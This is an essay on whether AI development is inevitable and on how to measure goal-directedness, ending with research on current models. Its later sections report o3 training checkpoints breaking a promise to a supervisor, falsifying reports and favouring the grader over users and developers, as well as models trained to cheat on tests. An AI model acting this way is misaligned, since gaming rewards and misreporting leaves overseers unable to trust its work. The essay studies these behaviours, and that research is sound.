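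Barnett and colleagues conclude from this that people can delay or regulate a technology but cannot forgo it if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This is close to Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism. They think AI offers such advantages because a machine could in principle do any task. A cleaner with a better vacuum still cleans one room at a time, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. They say any country that refused such machines would fall behind, so the only real choice is whether to hurry the change or wait for others to make it. They favour hurrying, mainly because they expect AI to bring great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives.

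### Replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the most detailed reply. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to serve individual people, so both sides have a commercial interest in winning the argument.

Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Other inventions disappeared. The Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. If the best solution to a problem can go unused for centuries, the tech tree determines less about how technology develops than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

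Barnett and colleagues could answer that a cart is worth little without a strong animal, so the wheel never offered the Aztecs an overwhelming advantage. Drago's main complaint is that such answers make Mechanize's claim unfalsifiable, because its defenders can dismiss as unimportant any technology that people did not adopt. As with Dafoe's theory, the remedy is to measure a technology's advantage separately from its adoption, for example by how much more a porter could move with a barrow.

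*Human agency at stake* describes a different reply, that technological histories diverge instead of converging. Printers in China, for example, had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but Chinese needs thousands of characters, and they mostly kept carving whole pages into wooden blocks. In Europe, where an alphabet needed far fewer pieces of type, movable type soon made books cheap. Both societies arrived at the invention, which fits the view of Mechanize's founders, but its effects depended on the society using it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

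Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Kulveit sees a race between people who build tools for cooperation and people who build machines to replace workers. A civilisation that could make and keep agreements might choose which technologies to develop. But institutions for worldwide cooperation have usually taken decades to build, and AI may develop too quickly for that. Matthew Barnett responded by discussing the morality of the change instead. He opposes AI taking power by force, but thinks a peaceful transfer of power through law and trade would probably be good, or at least neutral.

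Even a determinist can think that choices matter. *Water Above the Ocean* is by a self-described technodeterminist, who accepts that Britain was always going to lose its empire. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The same outcome can come about in ways that are very different for the people living through it. Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, which implies that they have some control over how much time a society has to prepare.

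### Has anyone ever refused a useful technology?

Past cases of restraint can test the claim that competition defeats every attempt to refuse a technology, as long as we consider how much each technology offered its adopters. The first four cases below are the ones people cite most often as proof that humans have a choice. Mechanize's founders regard the last case as the true test.

| Technology | What people achieved | Advantage to adopters |
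|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Stopped it, so far | Small, and decades away |
| Biological weapons | Mostly stopped it, after a huge violation | Small for states with other powerful weapons |
| Nuclear power | Slowed it, and ended it in a few countries | Moderate, because other fuels do the same job |
| Renewable energy | Sped it up | Negative at first, considerable later |
| Nuclear weapons | Limited their spread | Very large |

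Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child. Many countries ban human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They are right that the advantage would come slowly. A government that cloned its best physicists would wait twenty years or more for the clones to grow up, and they might not choose physics. Still, the bans contradict the essay's broader claim that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once conditions allow. They have also lasted about thirty years, and a delay that long would matter a great deal for AI.

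The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and states agreed a worldwide ban in 1972. A nuclear power lost fairly little by giving these weapons up, because germs spread unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own side. Yet the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors to detect the programme, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A state may want a weapon that isn't very useful if it suspects that its rival has one.

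Americans nearly stopped building nuclear reactors, but existing ones still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, therefore overstate the change when they write that Americans "nearly ended" nuclear power. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from them. Barnett and colleagues attribute the restraint on nuclear power to the availability of coal, oil and gas. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that a reactor accident mostly harms the country that owns the reactor, so no government gained by being more careless than its neighbours. For this reason nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not produce an arms race.

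Narayanan and Kapoor expect most uses of AI to resemble nuclear power in this respect. They add that governments have often ended domestic races to cut corners on safety. American steamboat companies, mines and meatpackers once saved money by leaving others to bear the cost of accidents, until regulators made the companies bear it themselves. Unlike these industries, rival states have no government above them that can bind every competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although Dafoe's theory would predict the strongest pressure there.

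Renewable energy is Drago's favourite case, because people changed the direction of a technology without banning anything. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power when both cost more than coal. Manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they sold more of it, and renewables can now compete on price. Drago says that they produce close to half of all electricity, but the worldwide share is about a third. Still, the strategy worked, because early subsidies changed which technology was profitable and competition then helped to spread it.

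Drago wants to do the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Such tools have more potential customers than full automation does, so their makers might improve them faster. Solar electricity does the same job as electricity from coal, so buyers have no reason to prefer coal once solar panels are cheap enough. The comparison is weaker for AI assistants because an employer who buys one must still pay the person it assists. However cheap the assistant becomes, full automation will cost less unless that person contributes something the machine can't. Drago thinks people's unwritten knowledge and judgement could be that contribution, but admits that it may not be enough for every task forever.

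Nuclear weapons offered an enormous advantage, and nobody prevented their invention. But only nine states have them today, although many more could have built them, and South Africa dismantled its own. The world's stockpile has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and no one has used one in war since 1945. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the limits on their spread to a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These efforts could succeed because a bomb needs material that is very hard to produce, such as enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

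None of the five cases shows people completely giving up something that offered a quick and overwhelming advantage, so Barnett and colleagues may be right about that. But their stream metaphor suggests much more. People have kept nuclear weapons, the most powerful ever made, from most governments for eighty years, and that changed history even though the weapons exist.

### How belief in inevitability can start a race

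Expecting a technology to arrive can help bring it about. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, studied predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task. They argue that confidence in these predictions rests on assumptions about history that no experiment can settle, such as continued exponential progress in technology. Yet people who are confident AGI will arrive have a strong reason to try to build it first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

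A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Two companies are each deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system. Each values the outcome at 10 if both hold back, at 0 if it holds back and its rival builds, and at 6 if it builds, whatever the rival does. If a company thinks its rival will build with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 6 only when *p* is below 0.4. The company therefore waits at *p* = 0.3, where holding back is worth 7, but builds at *p* = 0.5, where it is worth 5, even though the technology and the companies' wishes are the same in both cases. If each company thinks the other is as likely as not to build, both will build, and their suspicions will prove correct.

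In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became public through a lawsuit. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI that December. *AI is not normal technology* reports that many people at the leading AI companies now believe the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to reach superintelligence first with a safe system. People who believe this have more reason to hurry the more dangerous they think the technology is.

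Fisher and Severini trace the history of an idea but don't measure how much it has changed what companies do. Belief matters in the model only because each company would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Suppose instead that a company values building at 12 when its rival holds back and at 6 when its rival builds. It does better by building in either case, because it values holding back at only 10 when its rival holds back and 0 when its rival builds. Persuading both companies that AI is not inevitable would then not change what they do. They would stop only if something altered the payoffs, such as an agreement that punished whichever built first.

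## When is it right to say that a system pursues a goal?

The model of two rival companies used only each company's preferences and beliefs, not its internal workings, to predict whether it would build a dangerous AI system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the **intentional stance**. An observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires, asks what a rational being with those beliefs and desires would do, and expects the system to do that.

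Dennett described two alternatives to the intentional stance. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance predicts it from what the system is for, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance, which attributes them to it, reliably predicts its behaviour across many situations, and that nothing further inside the system is required.

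*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses examples based on Dennett's to show that the stance helps more with some systems than with others. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds little, because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the whole path. But "it wants to win" describes a go-playing program far more briefly than a list of the numbers that determine its moves. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

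### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. On the "device" hypothesis, it follows a rule that gives its next move from what is in front of it and which way it last moved. On the "agent" hypothesis, it is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The two hypotheses start with equal odds, and Bayes' rule then gives:

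P(agent, given the moves) = P(moves, if agent) ÷ [P(moves, if agent) + P(moves, if device)]

When the triangle ran in circles, its moves were more than 200 million times as probable under the device hypothesis as under the agent hypothesis. When it went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. A trip to another balloon took 66 steps instead of 36, but still favoured the agent hypothesis by nearly 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule described the route even less well.

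In another run, the triangle moved toward one balloon, then turned away and went to a different one. The agent hypothesis was far more probable than the device hypothesis if it allowed for a change of goal, but less probable if it didn't. The answer therefore depends partly on which hypotheses the observer thinks of. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their result a subjective probability.

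### What if the cheese moved?

This method looks only at what a system did, and a system can produce a result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects.

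The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. A quarter of the time, it slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, these probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent by this definition, while one that learns of it and still goes right was probably following a habit.

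The definition gives an odd result for thermostats. Suppose an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs that learn by reinforcement (trial and reward). The finished program usually won't adapt, but training would have produced a different program if the world had been different. The distinction is less sharp for today's language models, which can often change course mid-task when told that circumstances have changed.

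### Scoring a mouse in bits

Dennett's intentional stance can be more or less useful for predicting a system, so it fits poorly with a yes-or-no definition of pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer predicts a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse stands where two paths meet. Before each trial, an experimenter puts cheese at the end of one path, chosen by a coin toss, and the mouse can smell which path it is. To test the idea that the mouse wants cheese, the observer gives each outcome a value *U*, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The observer also needs to allow for mice that want cheese but are bad at getting it. A number β, which measures competence, does this job. For one choice among *n* options, the formula is:

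score = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log₂ P(choice) − log₂ (1/*n*)]

where P(choice) = exp(β × *U*(choice)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × *U*) over all *n* options)

When β is 0, the model gives both paths equal probability. As β grows, it gives the cheese path a higher probability. MacDermott and colleagues chose this form because it assumes as little as possible. Among all the ways of getting the cheese equally often, it is the most random. For a system that makes several choices, they add up the terms.

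If the mouse takes the cheese path 80% of the time, the best β is about 0.69, which makes the model predict the cheese path with probability 0.8. A coin-flip model gives each path 0.5. The average improvement is:

0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn the same result into 0.19. Other mice score as follows.

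| How often the mouse takes the cheese path | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |

The score of 0.28 for the mouse that succeeds four times in five is for a single choice. Over 100 choices it adds up to about 28 bits, which means the mouse's record is more than 200 million times as probable if it wants cheese as if it chose by coin toss. The mouse in the last row avoids cheese, but its behaviour is just as predictable, so its score is also positive. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give such a mouse a negative score.

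A mouse that always turns left would score 0 for wanting cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. But if the experimenter always put the cheese on the left, it would score a full bit. The score is therefore reliable only if the tested conditions vary enough, so moving the cheese matters here for the same reason as in Kenton and colleagues' test.

Easy goals also get lower scores, because hitting a bigger target is weaker evidence of aim. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four, and an ideal program's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the program's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for every target size. The program always went to the nearest target squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

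### Any behaviour maximises something

Many writers on AI risk have argued that a capable agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability), because otherwise others could exploit it. For example, someone who will pay a little to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A can keep losing money while returning to what they started with. This argument can seem to imply that any capable AI will pursue goals.

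The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. His example was a robot that just twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to everything else, but it isn't trying to do anything and won't resist someone who switches it off.

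*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a similar result. For any deterministic behaviour, some combination of a goal and an imagined environment makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The proof uses an imagined environment in which any other action makes success impossible. An observer who finds a goal that fits a system's behaviour has therefore learned nothing yet, because some goal always fits.

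One answer is to say that a system pursues a goal only if assuming the goal helps us predict what the system does. Ronny Fernandez argues for this in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. A very short computer program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then picked the action that best served the robot's supposed goal would be much longer and predict no better. Assuming a goal does help with a chess program, because imagining what a player who wants to win would do is much easier than working through the code by hand.

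Shah replied that meeting this standard isn't enough to show that an AI is dangerous, because laptops can meet it too. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted things, but they needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. Shah is right about danger, which also depends on what the goal is and how capable the system is. A mouse, for example, pursues goals but threatens almost nobody. The laptop example also shows how much the usefulness of the intentional stance depends on the observer, since an engineer has better ways to predict a laptop.

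MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting which goals count. An observer can score the mouse on where it ends up in relation to the cheese, but not on whether it turned left, because any mouse with fixed habits would score perfectly if its own movements counted as its goal. They warn against scoring a language model on the text it writes for the same reason. Researchers need to give such a model a task with a result outside the text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a model find its way through mazes.

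### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

An observer still has to choose which outcomes to measure, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires several such choices. The observer must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees counts as pursuing that temperature unless the observer has some principle that rules this out.

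Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They give several arguments, some stronger than others.

They first imagine a mouse that wants cheese in a grid that contains none. Its search looks like random wandering, so the measure gives it a score of 0. The example shows that a score of 0 does not prove that a system has no goal, but MacDermott and colleagues make the same point themselves.

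Their point about precision is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it want cheese that it could only eat tomorrow? These are different goals, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit all of them. An experimenter can distinguish any two by finding a situation where they would lead to different actions, but there will always be more goals that nobody has distinguished.

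Another example has two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning about it in turn. The standard diagrams assume that one agent acts in surroundings that don't respond to it strategically. Other methods can handle several agents, but the calculation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation when applying the measure to an economy.

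Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can settle whether it pursues a goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They infer that systems can encode the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. The experiment only weakly supports this broad claim, because raw weights are hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues instead studied a language model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of a maze and some of the model's planned moves through it.

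Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no score belongs to a system alone. But speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and we can still measure it. Two observers who agree on the outcomes, the rival hypotheses and the conditions will get the same score for the mouse, whatever either hoped to find.

Dennett also thought that the patterns were real. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They could foresee each motion of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker placed an order, but without the intentional stance they would miss that the broker could have moved or spoken in countless other ways and placed the same order.

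### What is left for someone who only wants to predict

To judge whether a mouse is pursuing cheese, a forecaster can compare that explanation with a rival, such as habit, and see which better predicts new cases. This doesn't require knowing whether the mouse really wants the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to this approach. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools, as long as people state the assumptions and use the measures where the assumptions hold.

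The forecaster does need to know whether a prediction will hold in new conditions. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a mouse that has learned to find cheese by searching for something yellow. In a laboratory where all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, "it wants cheese" and "it wants yellow things" predict the mouse's behavior equally well, and even years of trials would not help anyone choose between them. If the mouse is then offered white cheese and a yellow sponge, the first description predicts that it will go to the cheese, and the second that it will go to the sponge.

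MacDermott and colleagues admit that their score holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. This limit matters a great deal to holders of the actor view, who worry mainly about what AI systems would do with powers that nobody has yet given them. They need experiments that change the conditions, or evidence from inside the system. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo suggest one way to use evidence from inside the system in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). They check whether a system's internal workings are consistent with its holding beliefs, updating them and acting on them in the best way for some goal.

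### Firms and states

None of these tests requires a brain, so they can apply to organisations. The firm in Kenton and colleagues' example passes their test because it would change its price if customers responded differently. But an observer still needs to check which goal best predicts a firm's behaviour. If a company keeps making sales that lose it money but earn its chief executive a bonus, the executive's interests predict its behaviour better than profit does.

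The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a firm's goals are more than a summary of what its members want. They count an organisation as an agent if it forms views about the world, has aims, and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Keeping its views consistent can force it to depart from what most of its members think. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should build a factory if and only if demand will rise and costs will fall. One director expects both, another expects only demand to rise, and the third expects only costs to fall. Two of the three therefore oppose building. But if the firm adopts the majority view on demand and the majority view on costs, it must conclude that it should build.

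| | Will demand rise? | Will costs fall? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's views contradict each other. List and Pettit proved that every voting rule will sometimes produce such contradictions if it lets members hold any consistent set of opinions and treats all members alike and all questions alike. The firm can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and accepting the conclusion that follows. It will then build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. An observer could predict this correctly by treating the firm as having beliefs of its own, but not by asking the directors about the factory.

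States are agents on some questions but not on others. A government at war often acts as if it had a single aim. But the United States supported the price of tobacco until 2004 while warning its citizens not to smoke, and no single goal about smoking predicts both policies. An observer would predict them better by treating the agriculture and health departments as separate agents. Elections can also change a state's goals, so a state that reverses its policy every few years may look aimless to an observer whose model doesn't allow for such changes.

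### Does a market want production?

People often say that the market wants more of something, and thinking of it this way can help predict what will happen. When cheese becomes scarce, its price rises, dairies make more, and shops find new suppliers. If one supply route closes, cheese arrives by another, much as a hungry mouse tries a second path when the first is blocked. An observer who knew nothing about dairies could predict a lot of this by assuming that the market wanted cheese on the shelves.

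By List and Pettit's standard, though, a market isn't an agent, because it has no procedure for forming a single view. It works well even when half the traders expect prices to rise and the other half expect them to fall. Kenton and colleagues' test is more revealing, because it involves working out what would happen if producing more had a different effect. In most industries another producer adds to total output, but in a fishery another boat can reduce it by leaving too few fish to breed.

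Suppose each boat on a lake catches 20 − *N* tonnes of fish a year when there are *N* boats, and running a boat for a year costs as much as 4 tonnes of fish are worth. The total catch, *N* × (20 − *N*), is highest with ten boats, at 100 tonnes. An eleventh boat would still make a profit, because it would catch 9 tonnes, so new boats keep arriving until there are sixteen. Each then catches 4 tonnes and only covers its costs, and the total catch has fallen to 64 tonnes. The industry as a whole earns nothing with sixteen boats, though it would have earned the most with eight. We can therefore predict the outcome by assuming that each owner pursues their own profit, but not by assuming that the market pursues the largest catch or the largest profit for the industry.

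A mouse, like a market, has many parts, and it can pursue cheese even though none of its cells does. Its cells depend on the same body for survival and seldom gain by working against it. Boat owners can gain at one another's expense, so their market behaves as if it had a goal only while what profits each owner also increases their combined gain.

Markets can adapt even when their members don't. A bakery that never changes its prices may close when the cost of flour rises, and its customers will go to bakeries whose prices suit the new conditions. Prices across the market will adjust although no baker changed any. Similarly, a trained program may be unable to adapt even though the training process that produced it could. In both cases the adaptation comes from selection pressure, and an observer who examined only the individual bakery or program would miss it.

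The same question arises about Critch's "production web", an imagined network of automated companies that keeps producing after it has stopped serving people. Such a network might appear to pursue production above all. To check whether it does, an observer would have to ask what it would do if extra production were no longer profitable for the companies in it.

A council could answer that question for the lake by issuing only ten licences. Every owner would want the same thing as before, but the catch would rise from 64 tonnes to 100. A newcomer who saw only the result might say that the market wanted as much fish as possible.

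## How goal-directed are today's AI systems?

An experimenter has to guess what a mouse is after, but can simply give a language model a goal and measure how hard the model works towards it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with simulated building blocks. They measured how much of its ability a model uses, so a weak model that does its best scores higher than a strong one that stops early:

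score = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (best result the model's abilities allow − result of random choices)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but every reading contained a random error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model could measure by asking it only for the height of a single block. They then simulated the tower it would have built if it had measured that carefully throughout. A model that built a 16 cm tower would score 0.5 if random choices gave a 15 cm tower and the simulated tower was 17 cm.

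Most of the eight models fell short of a full score. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more readings, then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model.

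The eight models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from spring 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Everitt and colleagues also left out that period's reasoning models because they kept making up the simulated world's replies. We can therefore learn little from the scores about how hard current systems work. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal rather than building the tower well.

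### A maze with a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested whether something irrelevant could draw a model away from its assigned goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, navigate mazes. About 97% of its moves were the best available in the smallest mazes, and about 79% in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as usually turning right.

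In tests by Arghal and colleagues, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial when a locked door blocked the way. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. If so, that association competed with the assigned goal but rarely overrode it.

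Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the model made mistakes because it wasn't aiming for the goal or because it lacked knowledge. They recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, and on average about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right on that map. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves, but they suggest that the model was often heading for the goal with a bad map. The researchers could also predict the model's next move from its internal activity 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted five moves in a row only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

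Researchers can read a map from the model's activity, but it is still uncertain whether the model uses that map to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered that activity, the model's choices changed only if they altered all its layers at once.

### Systematic errors and random ones

If an AI system pursues the wrong goal, its failures should tend to point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this pattern by giving models the same problems repeatedly. They split each model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how widely its answers scatter around their own average:

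error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 100, and each of two models answers twice.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 and 112 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| 90 and 112 | 1 | 121 | 122 | 99% |

The two models are about equally inaccurate, but the top-row model's outputs are consistently too high, while the other's are scattered around a point that is almost correct.

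Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 in summer 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them all. The tasks were exam questions, programming problems and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent can't do this with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

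Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on hard ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a curve step by step. As these networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

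Critics replied that this is the wrong kind of incoherence to study, because it measures what share of a model's error comes from variance, not how often the model is wrong. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong only 1% of the time, the formula still attributes 99% of its error to variance. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. An AI could therefore score as highly incoherent and still be competent enough to carry out a plan against its owner's wishes.

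The critics also objected that longer tasks give a model more chances to make random mistakes, so the share of error due to variance could rise even if the model had the same wrong goal throughout. They added that a consistent error may come from ignorance rather than a goal, as when a pupil makes the same mistake in every long division.

Hägele and colleagues agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and they revised their summary to say that they meant only how errors vary between attempts. But they defended their main inference that a powerful model is less likely to sustain a harmful plan if it fails mostly through variance, because a wrong goal that appears in one attempt will probably be missing from the next. They also argued that companies train models to make fewer errors without aiming for any particular mix of errors, and that measured trends are a better guide to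 that mix than thought experiments.

This reply is reasonable for wrong goals that appear at random. Hägele and colleagues accept that it doesn't cover bad goals that training itself rewards, and they think researchers should give such goals more attention. Their method also needs a known right answer, so it would miss a model that answered every test question correctly but had some other aim.

### Working for the grader

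Training might reward the goal of getting a high score. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to do what they want and one that aims for a high score behave identically. As with the mouse and the yellow cheese, this behaviour doesn't show which goal the model has.

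Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by giving copies of a model opposite information about what the grader rewards. In each case, the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or developers, and they measured whose preference the model followed.

They mainly studied OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model that newer ones have overtaken. They used versions saved during a training run without safety training, so the results do not describe the publicly released o3. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The table shows the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

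| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise in about 87% of trials before it received any new information. It became honest when it learned that the grader valued honesty, even though it also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. A test on falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

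Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law more often as training went on. The model's choices between the other parties changed much less when the grader was not involved. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two.

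The effect is much stronger in some models than in others. Højmark and colleagues examined two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. After that training, the grader's influence on one coding choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. OpenAI probably gave o3 far more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, which might explain the difference, but the result is a good reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

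Newer models also provide some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic weakened the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was affecting what it did.

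### How training could select for a goal

A tendency can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, it is:

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers involve working out what the grader wants. These earn an average reward of 0.6, and the others earn 0.5. If each round of training scales each kind of answer in proportion to its average reward, the first kind rises from 50% of answers to 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 54.5%. After ten rounds with the same rewards, it reaches 86%.

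The equation closely matched a small simulated model, though real training is more complicated. Traits that tended to accompany good answers became more common even though the reward formula didn't include them, and traits that accompanied bad answers became rarer. A trait that appeared in no answer could not spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers another mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

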